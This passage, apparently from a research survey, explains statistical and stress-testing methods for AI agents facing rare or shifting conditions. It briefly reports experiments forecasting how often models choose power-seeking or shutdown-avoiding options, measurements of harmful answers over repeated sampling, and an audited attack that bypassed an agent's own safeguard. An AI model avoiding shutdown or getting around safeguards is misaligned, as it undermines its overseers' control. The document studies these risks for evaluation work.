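One way to understand the estimate is to remove each visit from the log in turn and check whether the other 11 include one of the same kind. They don't for the storm, the flood, the strike or the cyberattack, so 4 of the 12 visits would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. This estimates the chance of seeing a new kind after 11 visits rather than 12, so it is slightly too high on average. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimate for rare facts in training data, this bias is never more than 1/n.

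Random error is a much larger problem. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the least favourable set of probabilities, the mean squared error after n visits is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. With 12 visits, the typical error is then about 23 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 10% or 55%. A guarantee quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* holds with 95% confidence for any set of probabilities, but with 12 visits it allows an error of more than 100 points. Guaranteeing an error below 10 points would take about 2,600 visits.

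A low estimate also doesn't prove that few surprises remain. If the 12 visits had been to six kinds, twice each, the estimate would have been zero, although a seventh kind could still exist. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the probabilities, no method can reliably estimate the missing mass to within a given ratio of its true value, even with unlimited data. This matters for rare catastrophes because an operator wants to know whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%.

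The result also depends on how the evaluator defines a kind. Combining storms and floods into "severe weather" would leave only two kinds seen once and halve the estimate to one sixth. The evaluator should therefore group only disruptions that the agent would handle in much the same way. The evaluator should also count visits instead of hours, so that a ten-hour flood counts as seen once. *Just Wing It* notes that the Good–Turing estimate works on data from a Markov chain only under certain conditions.

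Two papers adapt the idea to testing AI systems. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) also counts conditions that have occurred too rarely to support a reliable score, which suits regimes visited only once or twice. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) covers developers who look at results during testing and decide when to stop. Someone who keeps testing until the Good–Turing estimate looks low tends to stop when it is low by chance. The paper's upper bound remains valid whenever the developer stops, but it still requires independent samples from a fixed distribution.

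The missing mass does not measure how well the agent would perform in a new regime. If the agent gets through 90% of disruptions of known kinds and a third of future disruptions will be of new kinds, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 60%, if it fails in every new regime, to 93%, if it never fails in one. If the estimate of one third is 23 percentage points too low, the lower bound falls to about 40%.

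### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Language-model developers have a related problem. They test a model on thousands of queries and then release it to people who send billions, so a dangerous response might not occur once during testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts such responses from how close each test query came to producing one.

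Their measure is the elicitation probability p, the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour if the model answers it again and again. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which is higher for riskier queries. The method takes the ten highest scores in the test and plots each against the logarithm of S, the fraction of queries that score higher. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that the points will lie close to a straight line for a broad class of distributions:

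log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Setting S to 1/n gives the score that about one query in n will exceed:

**forecast for n queries = −(log n + b) / a.**

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a 0.1% chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the highest score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries. Over 100,000 queries, the highest score should be 1 higher, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%. A failure would then be likely if users repeated the worst of those queries a few dozen times, even though the test contained no failures.

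Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

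They also forecast how often models would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, under 100,000 different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in cases where no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

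Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a more efficient way to measure the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered version, and correct for the change with the same kind of reweighting that off-policy evaluation uses. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

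Angell and colleagues also showed how much a single answer can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | With at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| **Phi-4** | 1.0% | 27.1% |
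| **Olmo-3-7B** | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Small changes in wording could also change the probability by several orders of magnitude. The team therefore wrote 25 versions of each of 309 requests, measured the risk on a random 30% of the 7,725 versions, and used the results to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was fairly easy, partly because the second set was only about twice as large as the first. If the team split the versions individually, as its description suggests, almost every request also had versions in both sets. In that case, the result is good evidence about new wordings of requests the team had already measured, but weak evidence about new requests.

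### More queries, not different ones

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their forecasts is the assumption that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They study "only shifts in the total number of queries", and they add that adversaries may adapt to the model and that people may use it in new settings.

The same limit applies to an agent in changing conditions. An operator could score each calm-weather taxi trip by its longest wait for remote help and forecast the longest wait in a million such trips. The forecast would not predict the waits during a blackout, even with ten times as much calm-weather data.

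Forecasts can fail even when the distribution stays the same, if the test happens to miss a rare kind of task. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) adds a separate term for this to its formula for the forecast's error, and the term always makes the forecast too low. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, and the rest contain none. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including no trap layouts, while a deployment of 1,920 has a 94% chance of including at least one. If the test includes none, the forecast's straight line describes only the layouts without traps.

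They found a similar error on real data. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, using real chatbot users' prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Missing kinds of prompt may not be the only reason, because the forecast is also too low when the true line curves upwards. But the results contrast sharply with the earlier ones from Jones and colleagues, who generated their queries about each substance from a common instruction, which probably made them more alike than prompts from real users.

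Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecasting method can't help if performance on common tasks carries little information about performance on rare ones. They instead train the agent so that the forecast becomes accurate. On the grid, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14, about as much as training the agent to do better did. It also cut the agent's worst shortfall on new layouts by more than two thirds. However, the training sets were large enough to include layouts with traps. The researchers could generate as many of those as they needed, whereas the operator of a real agent would first have to work out what the missing regime might look like.

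## Building tests for regimes the data lacks

Bank supervisors have a similar problem, because a bank should be able to survive a crisis unlike any in its records. They ask banks to calculate their losses in a stress scenario, which is a specified severe condition. The usual ways of choosing the scenario all have equivalents for agents:

| Method | What a bank does | What an agent's operator could do |
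|---|---|---|
| **Historical replay** | Applies the losses of a past crisis to its present loans and investments | Feeds the agent the faults and traffic of a past outage |
| **Hypothetical scenario** | Calculates its losses in an invented recession | Runs the agent through an invented storm that closes an airport |
| **Reverse stress test** | Starts from a large loss and looks for events that would cause it | Starts from a failure, such as a two-hour wait for human help, and looks for conditions that would cause it |

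### Replays and invented scenarios

A replay is hard to dismiss as far-fetched because its events really happened together. But it covers only one occurrence of a regime, a language model may have been trained on accounts of the outcome, and the recorded conditions don't change in response to the agent's actions. Suppose Waymo replayed the San Francisco blackout with the waiting times its cars logged that evening. A new version of the software that asked for help half as often would face the same waits, even though fewer requests would have shortened the queue. A better test would replay the causes of the waits, such as the dark signals and the number of assistants on duty, and have the simulation calculate the queue.

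An invented scenario can go beyond anything on record. The Bank of England is using one to test how a severe downturn would spread through private markets, where companies raise money outside public exchanges. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes the scenario, in which a "severe but plausible" supply and geopolitical shock causes a deep recession and AI companies also fall in value.

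For an agent that handles an airline's refunds, the scenario could be a storm that closes the main airport for two days. Requests rise to five times their usual number, a third of calls to the booking system time out over a six-hour period, and customers who get no answer write again. The tester should specify how severe each condition gets and how long it lasts, because duration is part of what makes an outage difficult.

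### Working backwards from a failure

ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* describes a 2026 reverse stress test in which the European Central Bank told 110 banks to suppose that a geopolitical event had reduced their core capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. Each bank then had to design a scenario that would cause that loss. The 3-point threshold was slightly worse than the median loss of 2.25 to 2.5 points in banking sectors that lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years.

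The same method works for the refund agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it receives 600 requests an hour and passes 10% of them to 12 staff, who can each handle ten an hour. The staff then receive 60 requests and could handle 120. The airline defines failure as a two-hour wait, which means a queue of 240. For the queue to get that long within four hours, it must grow by 60 an hour, so 180 requests must reach the staff each hour. Several conditions would cause this:

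| Requests per hour | Share passed to staff |
|---|---|
| **1,800 (three times normal)** | 10% |
| **600 (normal)** | 30% |
| **900 (one and a half times normal)** | 20% |

A tester inventing scenarios would probably think of a threefold surge. The combination in the last row is easier to overlook because neither change is dramatic.

Some banks' scenarios needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. ECB Banking Supervision notes that an implausibly severe scenario could mean either that a bank has little risk or that its model doesn't react enough to bad conditions. If the airline's simulation produced a two-hour wait only after traffic rose twentyfold, the airline should check whether the simulation reacts too little, perhaps because it leaves out customers who write again.

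Many banks also planned similar rescue measures, which may work less well if they all use them at once. An agent's operator may likewise plan to switch to another company's model during an outage, but thousands of other operators may plan to do the same. The ECB did not let banks assume any new government support. Similarly, an operator shouldn't assume that a supplier will fix its systems early.

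### Measuring how plausible a scenario is

A test can always be made harsh enough for an agent to fail, so a failure means little unless the scenario could happen. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, measure plausibility with the Mahalanobis distance:

**distance = √[(r − μ)ᵀ × Cov⁻¹ × (r − μ)]**

r is the list of values in the scenario, such as traffic and tool delay, μ is the list of their averages, and Cov is the matrix of their variances and covariances. A larger distance means a less plausible scenario. The distance is roughly the number of standard deviations between the scenario and normal conditions, after allowing for how the values usually move together.

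With two signals that are a and b standard deviations above average and have correlation ρ, the formula becomes

distance² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose traffic is three standard deviations above average, and its correlation with tool delay is 0.6. The distance then depends on the tool delay in the scenario:

| Tool delay | Distance |
|---|---|
| **3 standard deviations above average** | 3.35 |
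| **1.8 above average** | 3.00 |
| **Average** | 3.75 |
| **3 below average** | 6.71 |

The most plausible delay is 1.8 standard deviations above average, as the correlation predicts (0.6 × 3). Breuer and colleagues prove more generally, for the normal distribution and others with a similar shape, that a scenario that fixes only some values is most plausible when the others are set to their expected values given the fixed ones. Testers often change one condition and leave the rest at their usual levels. In this example, that would make the scenario milder and less plausible than one that also slowed the tools.

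The distance also makes the trade-off between severity and plausibility explicit. The tester chooses a maximum distance k and looks for the most damaging scenario within it. A higher k allows more severe but less plausible scenarios.

However, how rare a given distance is depends on the number of signals. If the signals are normally distributed, only 1.1% of hours lie beyond a distance of 3 when there are two signals, but 53% do when there are ten. One could instead choose a region that contains, say, 95% of cases, but that region stretches further as signals are added, even irrelevant ones. In an example that Breuer and colleagues cite, two managers described the same bond portfolio with 150 and 310 risk factors, and the one using 310 calculated a maximum loss 1.4 times as high. Distances are therefore best for comparing scenarios that use the same signals.

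Hidden regimes cause a more serious problem, because most of the data behind μ and Cov usually come from calm conditions. In the hypothetical market used earlier to explain Hamilton's filter, daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% in calm and 3% in a crisis. A 6% fall has a distance of 6 when measured with the calm standard deviation, and a fall at least that large should happen about once in a billion days. With the crisis standard deviation, the distance is only 2, and such a fall happens on about one crisis day in 44. The tester should therefore measure distance within each regime and treat the chance of entering the regime separately.

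Testers can't calculate a distance for a regime that has never occurred, because they have no data on it. They could borrow the averages and correlations from another city's outages or another country's crashes, but they would have to defend the comparison. If the comparison is poor, the distance is only a guess, even though its precision makes it look measured.

### Searching for failures automatically

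People who write scenarios tend to think of crises they have lived through or read about. Breuer and colleagues warn that hand-picked scenarios can create an "illusion of safety" by leaving out harmful but plausible conditions. They propose having a computer search all scenarios within a plausibility limit for the worst case.

They developed the method for loan portfolios, where a model calculates the expected loss in any scenario. Finding out how an agent would do takes an actual run, but the search can follow the same idea:

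1. List the conditions that the search may change, such as traffic, error rates, the length of an outage and the number of staff, and give each a range.
2. Set a limit on plausibility.
3. Choose a measure of damage that changes gradually, such as the longest queue. A pass or fail result gives the search nothing to follow until the agent fails.
4. Run the agent in randomly chosen scenarios, then make small changes to the worst ones and keep those that cause more damage.
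5. Repeat the worst scenarios with new seeds, because the worst of many noisy results is partly bad luck.
6. Return each condition to normal in turn to find out which ones the failure needs.

Choosing scenarios at random works fairly well on its own if failures are not too rare. When 1% of possible scenarios cause a failure, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. When 0.1% do, the chance falls to 26%, and step 4 becomes much more important.

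A search is particularly good at finding harmful combinations of conditions. Breuer and colleagues define a condition's loss contribution as the damage it does alone, divided by the damage in the full scenario. Suppose an agent normally fails 2% of tasks, but fails 6% when traffic is heavy, 5% when its tools are slow, and 40% when both happen together. The full scenario raises the failure rate by 38 percentage points. Heavy traffic alone raises it by 4 points, a contribution of 11%, and slow tools alone raise it by 3, a contribution of 8%. The two contributions add up to only 18%, so most of the damage comes from the combination. An engineer who tested each condition separately would probably have approved the agent.

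A systematic search covers only the conditions that someone has chosen to let it change. Breuer and colleagues argue that such a search can't miss a harmful scenario that is plausible enough, but that is true only within their model of the risks. People no longer have to imagine each scenario, but they can still leave out a condition they didn't think of. For example, a search that changed only the weather, the junction and the traffic around a single robotaxi would never produce a queue of requests from hundreds of cars.

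The search may also find failures that depend on mistakes in the simulator, such as a customer who sends 10,000 messages in a second, so an engineer has to check that each failure could really happen. The search can't be used to estimate how often failures occur, because it deliberately looks for bad conditions. The failures it finds are best used as a starting point for repairs and as permanent additions to the test suite.

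### Periods under attack

Attackers choose their targets, unlike storms and market crashes, so the frequency of attacks depends partly on how well they work. Suppose an agent completes 98% of tasks safely in normal conditions and 70% under attack. If the developer assumes that 0.1% of tasks will come under attack, the average is 97.97%, which almost hides the weakness. But an attacker who succeeds 30% of the time has good reason to continue, and if attacks rise to 20% of tasks, the average falls to 92.4%. The developer should therefore report the 70% separately rather than average it over an assumed frequency.

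An agent's score under attack also depends on the attacker's effort. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time. A report should state how many attempts the testers made, what they knew about the agent, and whether they could change their approach after seeing its responses. A static set of old attacks will usually give too high a score, especially if the developer has already fixed the weaknesses they exploit. Even a score against skilled testers is best read as an upper limit, since a real attacker may be more skilled or more patient.

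Attackers can also wait until the agent or its staff are already struggling. If human reviewers are the main defence, testers should repeat some attacks during a simulated outage that keeps the reviewers busy.

Alzahrani's October 2026 audit illustrates why results for different attacks need to be reported separately. It tested a portfolio agent under four kinds of attack in the synthetic market described earlier. Without an attack, the agent had a Sharpe ratio of 0.56 and a maximum drawdown of 10.5%. Under one attack, the Sharpe ratio rose to 0.83, but the drawdown also rose, to 16.7%. Averaged over all four attacks, the Sharpe ratio would be 0.60, which would suggest that attacks slightly help the agent. Each condition had only five runs, and the results varied a lot, so none of the individual changes in the Sharpe ratio is reliable.

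Another attack bypassed the check that the agent runs on its own forecasts. The drawdown was then 9.9%, the smallest of all, so a tester couldn't have told from the results that a safeguard was missing. Testers should measure the outcome and also check that safeguards still work during an attack. Alzahrani also specified a fifth attack, on the component that enforces the agent's limits, but didn't run it. The audit lists it as "not evaluated", which is much better than leaving it out.

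### Testing many copies together

Selling shares in a crash may be sensible for one agent, but if thousands sell at once, they can make the crash worse. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warns that agents could amplify volatility under stress if they respond similarly to the same triggers. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even if every agent works as intended.

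A simple example shows why tests of one agent can't reveal the problem. Suppose 100 agents each sell after the market has fallen by a certain amount, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.1 percentage points. The market then falls 3% for some outside reason:

| When the agents sell | What happens | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| **All at a 3% fall** | All 100 sell at once | 13% |
| **At 3%, 3.05%, 3.1% and so on** | Each sale triggers more sales until all 100 have sold | 13% |
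| **At 3%, 3.2%, 3.4% and so on** | One agent sells, and the fall stops before the next one's limit | 3.1% |

Tested alone, each of these agents would appear to have almost no effect on the market. Whether they cause a crash together depends on how far apart their limits are compared with the effect of each sale. The second row shows that agents don't have to be identical to cause one.

Some evidence suggests that language models are less prone to copying others than people are. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on herd behaviour with language models as the investors. The models relied mainly on their own private information and less on market trends, which could mean fewer price bubbles. But agents that run on the same model and read the same news may have nearly identical "private" information, so they can act alike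 without copying one another. In the trading tournament described earlier, almost half of the active accounts bought the same token within an hour. Hansen and Lee's result therefore doesn't settle whether similar agents will sell together.

*Project Logos* (2026), a June announcement by the Bank for International Settlements, describes a plan to place language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare the agents' choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are partners in the project. The announcement reports no results.

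Breeden also mentions the Bank's multi-round simulations, in which firms learn what others have done and then act again. Operators can test a fleet the same way. All the copies act, the simulator updates the prices or queues they share, and the copies see the new conditions before the next round. The operator repeats the test with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies and looks for the point where results get sharply worse. A fleet can do well until it reaches the capacity of a shared resource, as Waymo's did.

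Running 1,000 copies of a language-model agent may be too expensive, but a tester can instead run 50 and count each one's actions 20 times. This exaggerates how closely the agents act together, because real copies would differ slightly. The tester should therefore check a bad result with more copies. The tester should also vary the agents' instructions, starting positions and underlying models by realistic amounts. If a mixture of models does much better than copies of one, the operator may be able to reduce the risk by using several models.

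### Market tests and cyber tests

The Bank of England also worries about AI in the hands of attackers, but that needs a different kind of test:

| | Agents' behaviour in markets | Cyber resilience |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Do agents that work as intended make a crash worse? | Can firms keep services running, or restore them, after an attack or fault? |
| **Useful measures** | How alike the agents' trades are, and how far prices fall | How long payments and account access are down |
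| **Bank of England work** | Project Logos, and possibly a future system-wide exercise | An AI scenario in the 2027 resilience test |

A good result on one test is no evidence about the other. A bank could restore its payment system within an hour and still have trading agents that all sell at once. A single event could cause both problems, but separate scores would show which one needs fixing.

Earlier in the year, a parliamentary committee recommended that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority carry out AI-specific stress tests of market shocks. In April, Breeden (2026) agreed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that such methods are valuable. The letter describes AI scenarios that will inform the Bank's existing stress tests, and separate simulations of herding. It doesn't commit the Bank to a dedicated stress test of trading agents. In October, Claims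 Journal reported that the Bank was considering AI turmoil for its next system-wide exercise but had not decided.

The plans for cyber resilience are firmer. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models. It will examine how firms respond to disruption and restore their services. Another exercise, scheduled for December 2026, will cover how the authorities coordinate during several incidents at once.

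The Bank still has some time to prepare its market tests. The Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited so far. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. But 46% already used agents that can act within set limits, so it would be unwise to wait for full autonomy before testing how agents behave together.

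### Dividing 1,000 runs among regimes

A tester who can create crises on demand has to decide how many runs to spend on them. The answer depends on which figure the test is meant to estimate. Suppose crises make up 5% of an agent's tasks, and the agent succeeds on 95% of calm tasks and 50% of crisis tasks. A single result in regime r, with success rate s_r, has a standard deviation of

σ_r = √(s_r × (1 − s_r)),

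which is 0.218 in calm and 0.5 in a crisis. To estimate the long-run average as precisely as possible, the number of runs in each regime should be proportional to w_r × σ_r, where w_r is the regime's share. That gives 0.95 × 0.218 = 0.207 for calm and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for a crisis, so crises should get 0.025/0.232, or about 11% of the runs.

To know each regime's score equally well, the number of runs should be proportional to σ_r² instead, which gives crises 0.25/0.2975, or about 84%. Other aims fall in between:

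| Aim | Crisis runs out of 1,000 | Standard error of the average | Standard error of the crisis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match the real shares** | 50 | 0.76 points | 7.1 points |
| **Most precise average** | 108 | 0.73 points | 4.8 points |
| **Most precise expected cost, if crisis failures cost ten times as much** | 547 | 0.98 points | 2.1 points |
| **Most precise gap between regimes** | 696 | 1.19 points | 1.9 points |
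| **Equal precision in each regime** | 840 | 1.64 points | 1.7 points |

Dividing the runs to make the average as precise as possible is barely better than matching each regime's real share. Giving the crisis regime more of the runs makes the crisis score much more precise and the average only somewhat less precise. With 547 crisis runs, the crisis score's standard error is less than half what it is with 108, while the average's is about a third larger than the minimum. This is usually worthwhile unless only the average matters.

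The tester must then reweight the results by how often each regime occurs, as described earlier. With 840 crisis runs out of 1,000, the agent should pass about 57% of the runs, but its long-run pass rate is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 50%, or 92.75%.

The best way to divide the runs depends on the success rates, which are unknown before the test. A tester can start with 50 runs in each regime, estimate the rates, and divide the remaining 900 accordingly. Uncertainty about the crisis share is often a larger source of error. Each percentage point of crisis share changes the average success rate by 0.45 points. If the share could be anywhere from 3% to 7%, the average could be anywhere from 91.9% to 93.7%, and extra runs would not narrow that range.

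These calculations also assume independent runs, so the tester should run the agent once in each of many different storms. A simulator can provide those storms.

### Regime-switching simulators

A regime-switching simulator generates artificial data from a model such as a hidden Markov model. It records the regime at each step, so the tester knows exactly when each crisis began. The tester can also start a run in the middle of a crisis instead of simulating years of data until one occurs.

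The tester can produce the observations by choosing a probability distribution for each regime, resampling days from past visits to the same regime, or training a generative model to create new days. Resampling is simple and preserves real detail, but it can only rearrange crises that have already happened. A generative model might produce new crises, but they could be unrealistic.

Comparing all simulated days with all real days at once is a poor way to check a simulator. In the hypothetical market, crises occur on 5% of days. If a faulty simulator replaced every crisis day with a calm day, the share of days with a return below any given level would still be within 1.2 percentage points of the true share. With 2,000 days of data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare distributions, needs a gap of about 3 points to detect a difference, so the simulator would probably pass.

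Alzahrani found a similar fault in practice when auditing an agent that manages a portfolio of ten assets and contains no language model. Each month, a hidden Markov model estimates the current regime, and a controller made of simple rules and a small learning algorithm chooses the settings. A diffusion model, a type of generative model often used to make images, then acts as the agent's regime simulator by creating 512 scenarios for the next period's returns. After a check on those scenarios, an optimiser chooses how much of each asset to hold. Because the surrounding market is also synthetic, Alzahrani knew what the scenarios should have looked like.

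Comparing regimes showed that the generator lost most of the difference between them, which the agent's own checks on the scenarios did not reveal. The true difference between mean returns in a bull market and a crisis, summed over the ten assets, was 313 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The generator reproduced only 90 of them, or 29%, even when Alzahrani specified the regime. Resampled historical data from the correct regime reproduced 101%.

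The resampled scenarios also led to better decisions, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 compared with 0.56 for the full agent. But the comparison favoured resampling, as Alzahrani acknowledges, because returns in each regime of this market always follow the same distribution, so past crisis days are a nearly perfect guide to future ones. Real crises differ from one another, so the result doesn't show that resampling is better in general. It does make resampling a good baseline, and a complicated simulator that can't beat it needs a strong justification.

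The fault came partly from having too few crises in the training data. Training on crisis days 15 times as often raised the share of the difference between regimes that the generator reproduced from 30% to 53%. Using 100 diffusion steps per scenario instead of 50 raised it from 30% to 76%. When Alzahrani combined both kinds of repair, the share rose from 47% to 186%, so the generator now exaggerated the difference. The pattern across assets was much closer to the truth, but the overall error in the difference grew. The agent's Sharpe ratio rose by 0.075, with a margin of error of 0.174, so the repair had no clear benefit. A tester should therefore check both the size and the pattern of the difference between regimes, and then check whether the agent's results change.

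The same check would work for a simulator in which a language model plays the customers of a service agent. The tester could use real logs to measure how customers' messages change from a normal day to an outage, such as how often people write again or ask to cancel, and then see whether the simulator shows the same change. If simulated customers stay polite and patient during an outage, the agent's score on simulated outages will probably be too high. A regime with no real logs can't be checked this way, but if the simulator gets recorded outages wrong, there is little reason to trust it on that regime.

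### Giving the agent room to respond

Even an accurate simulator can give a misleading result if the agent has too few actions available. Alzahrani measured how much perfect knowledge of the regime would be worth by simulating ideal investors under the same trading limits and costs:

| Ideal investor | Sharpe ratio | Gain over the fixed mix |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds the best fixed mix of two standard portfolios** | 0.78 | |
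| **Knows the regime and switches between those two portfolios** | 0.84 | +0.07 ± 0.08 |
| **Knows the regime and holds different asset weights in each** | 1.06 | +0.28 ± 0.08 |

Perfect knowledge of the regime produced a clear gain when the portfolio weights could be chosen freely. With only two portfolios to choose from, it seemed nearly worthless, since the interval for the gain includes zero. A developer who saw only this result might have concluded that better regime detection was a waste of effort.

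The larger gain may overstate the value of knowing the regime, because the third investor also had more freedom to choose good weights. An investor with freely chosen weights that stay the same in every regime would have been a better baseline. Comparing the second and third rows avoids this problem because both investors know the regime. The one with more actions does much better.

The same thing can happen with a service agent. Suppose retrying a failed request works 50% of the time during an outage, and the test lets the agent only retry or give up. An agent that recognises the outage will do no better than one that doesn't, because retrying is the best choice either way. If the test also lets the agent postpone requests until the outage ends, and this works 90% of the time, recognising the outage raises the success rate by 40 percentage points during outages, or by 2 points on average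 if outages affect 5% of tasks. A test should therefore include all the important actions the agent will have when deployed, such as waiting, warning customers or calling in staff.

One faulty component can also hide an improvement in another. When Alzahrani gave the agent's generator the true regime instead of an estimate, the Sharpe ratio changed by only 0.041, with a margin of error of 0.153. The generator was losing most of the information it received, so this result doesn't show that regime detection is unimportant. When Alzahrani bypassed the generator and supplied the optimiser with scenarios from the correct regime's history, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.47 to 1.14. The audit therefore classes the value of better detection as "unresolved". A developer who sees no benefit from a better crisis detector should likewise check whether the rest of the agent uses the detector's output before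 abandoning it.

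## Testing the switch between regimes and watching for it after release

An agent that handles both normal service and outages well can still do badly when one changes to the other. Suppose an airline's refund agent has two booking tools, a main one for normal service and a backup that works during outages. If a tester starts each run with the main tool's error message already on the screen, the agent may go straight to the backup and succeed on 90% of tasks. In a real outage, the agent has just finished hundreds of refunds with the main tool. If it keeps using that tool for the first eight tasks, succeeding on 10% of them, and then switches to the backup, its score over a 20-task outage is (8 × 0.10 + 12 × 0.90) / 20, or 58%.

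Some delay is unavoidable, because one failed call is weak evidence of an outage, just as one dark traffic light was. Agents can also be slow to abandon strategies that have worked. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents learn in unfamiliar environments, found that they reuse earlier strategies more often than people do and try less varied ones. Stored knowledge adds to the problem. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, studied agents that save a finished chain of reasoning so that they can answer similar questions in one step. This saves effort and avoids errors, but the agent keeps giving the old answer after the underlying facts change.

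### Designing a test with an unannounced change

A test of the switch has to include the agent's history in the old regime:

1. Let the agent work under one set of rules until its score levels off.
2. Change the rules without notice, at a point that varies between runs so that the agent can't learn when to expect it.
3. Check that the task still has a solution and that the old strategy no longer works.
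4. Continue for long enough that a slow agent could recover.

The tester also needs controls, because a score can fall after the change for other reasons:

| Control | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| **Same run, no change** | The effect of the change from the effect of a long run |
| **New rules from the start** | The difficulty of the new regime from the difficulty of switching |
| **Same change, announced** | Failing to notice the change from failing to deal with it |

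If an agent's score falls from 92% to 71% in the changed runs and from 92% to 88% in the unchanged ones, the change accounts for about 17 points of the drop. The unchanged runs also show how often the agent falsely detects a change.

Besides the scores before and after the switch, the tester should measure the detection delay and the recovery time. Measuring the delay requires a visible sign of detection, such as the first time the agent reports a change or tries the backup tool. Recovery time can be the number of tasks until the score is back within, say, five points of the unchanged control. The tester should separately report the share of runs that never recover. Otherwise an agent that recovers after five tasks in half its runs and never in the rest would look faster than one that always recovers after twelve.

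Researchers have begun to build such tests. For example, *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a grid puzzle whose dynamics can change mid-run. Three other 2026 studies give more detail on what happens to agents when their environment changes.

### Breaking the assumption behind a strategy

AGNI automatically makes pairs of tasks that differ in one condition. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, used it on agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. GPT-5.5 first attempts a task eight times. The same model, in another role, reads the attempts and lists what the successful ones assumed, for instance that the agent can write to a certain folder. It then changes the environment to break one of these assumptions, perhaps by making the folder read-only. The instructions and the grading stay the same.

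The researchers kept a pair only if the original reference solution failed in the new environment, an adapted solution worked, and GPT-5.5 solved the new version at least once. They then gave seven models five attempts at each of 345 pairs from three sources. On the 140 pairs from one source, called Endless Terminals, the success rates were:

| Model | Original task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
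| **GPT-5.5** | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| **Kimi 2.6** | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash** | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 64.5% | 23.6% |

The average drop was 31 percentage points on this source, and 26 and 17 points on the other two. A developer who chose between GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi 2.6 by their original scores would have picked the model that scored 13 points worse after a change.

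When the instructions disclosed the change, the models recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. Failing to notice the change doesn't fully explain the loss, because GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok 4.20. Weaker models more often retried the approach that had failed.

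AGNI's changes are in place from the start of the task, so the agent's wrong assumption comes from its training rather than from earlier success in the same environment. The study therefore can't measure how long an agent takes to detect a switch. GPT-5.5 also built the tasks, filtered them by whether it could solve them and judged the runs, which may inflate its scores.

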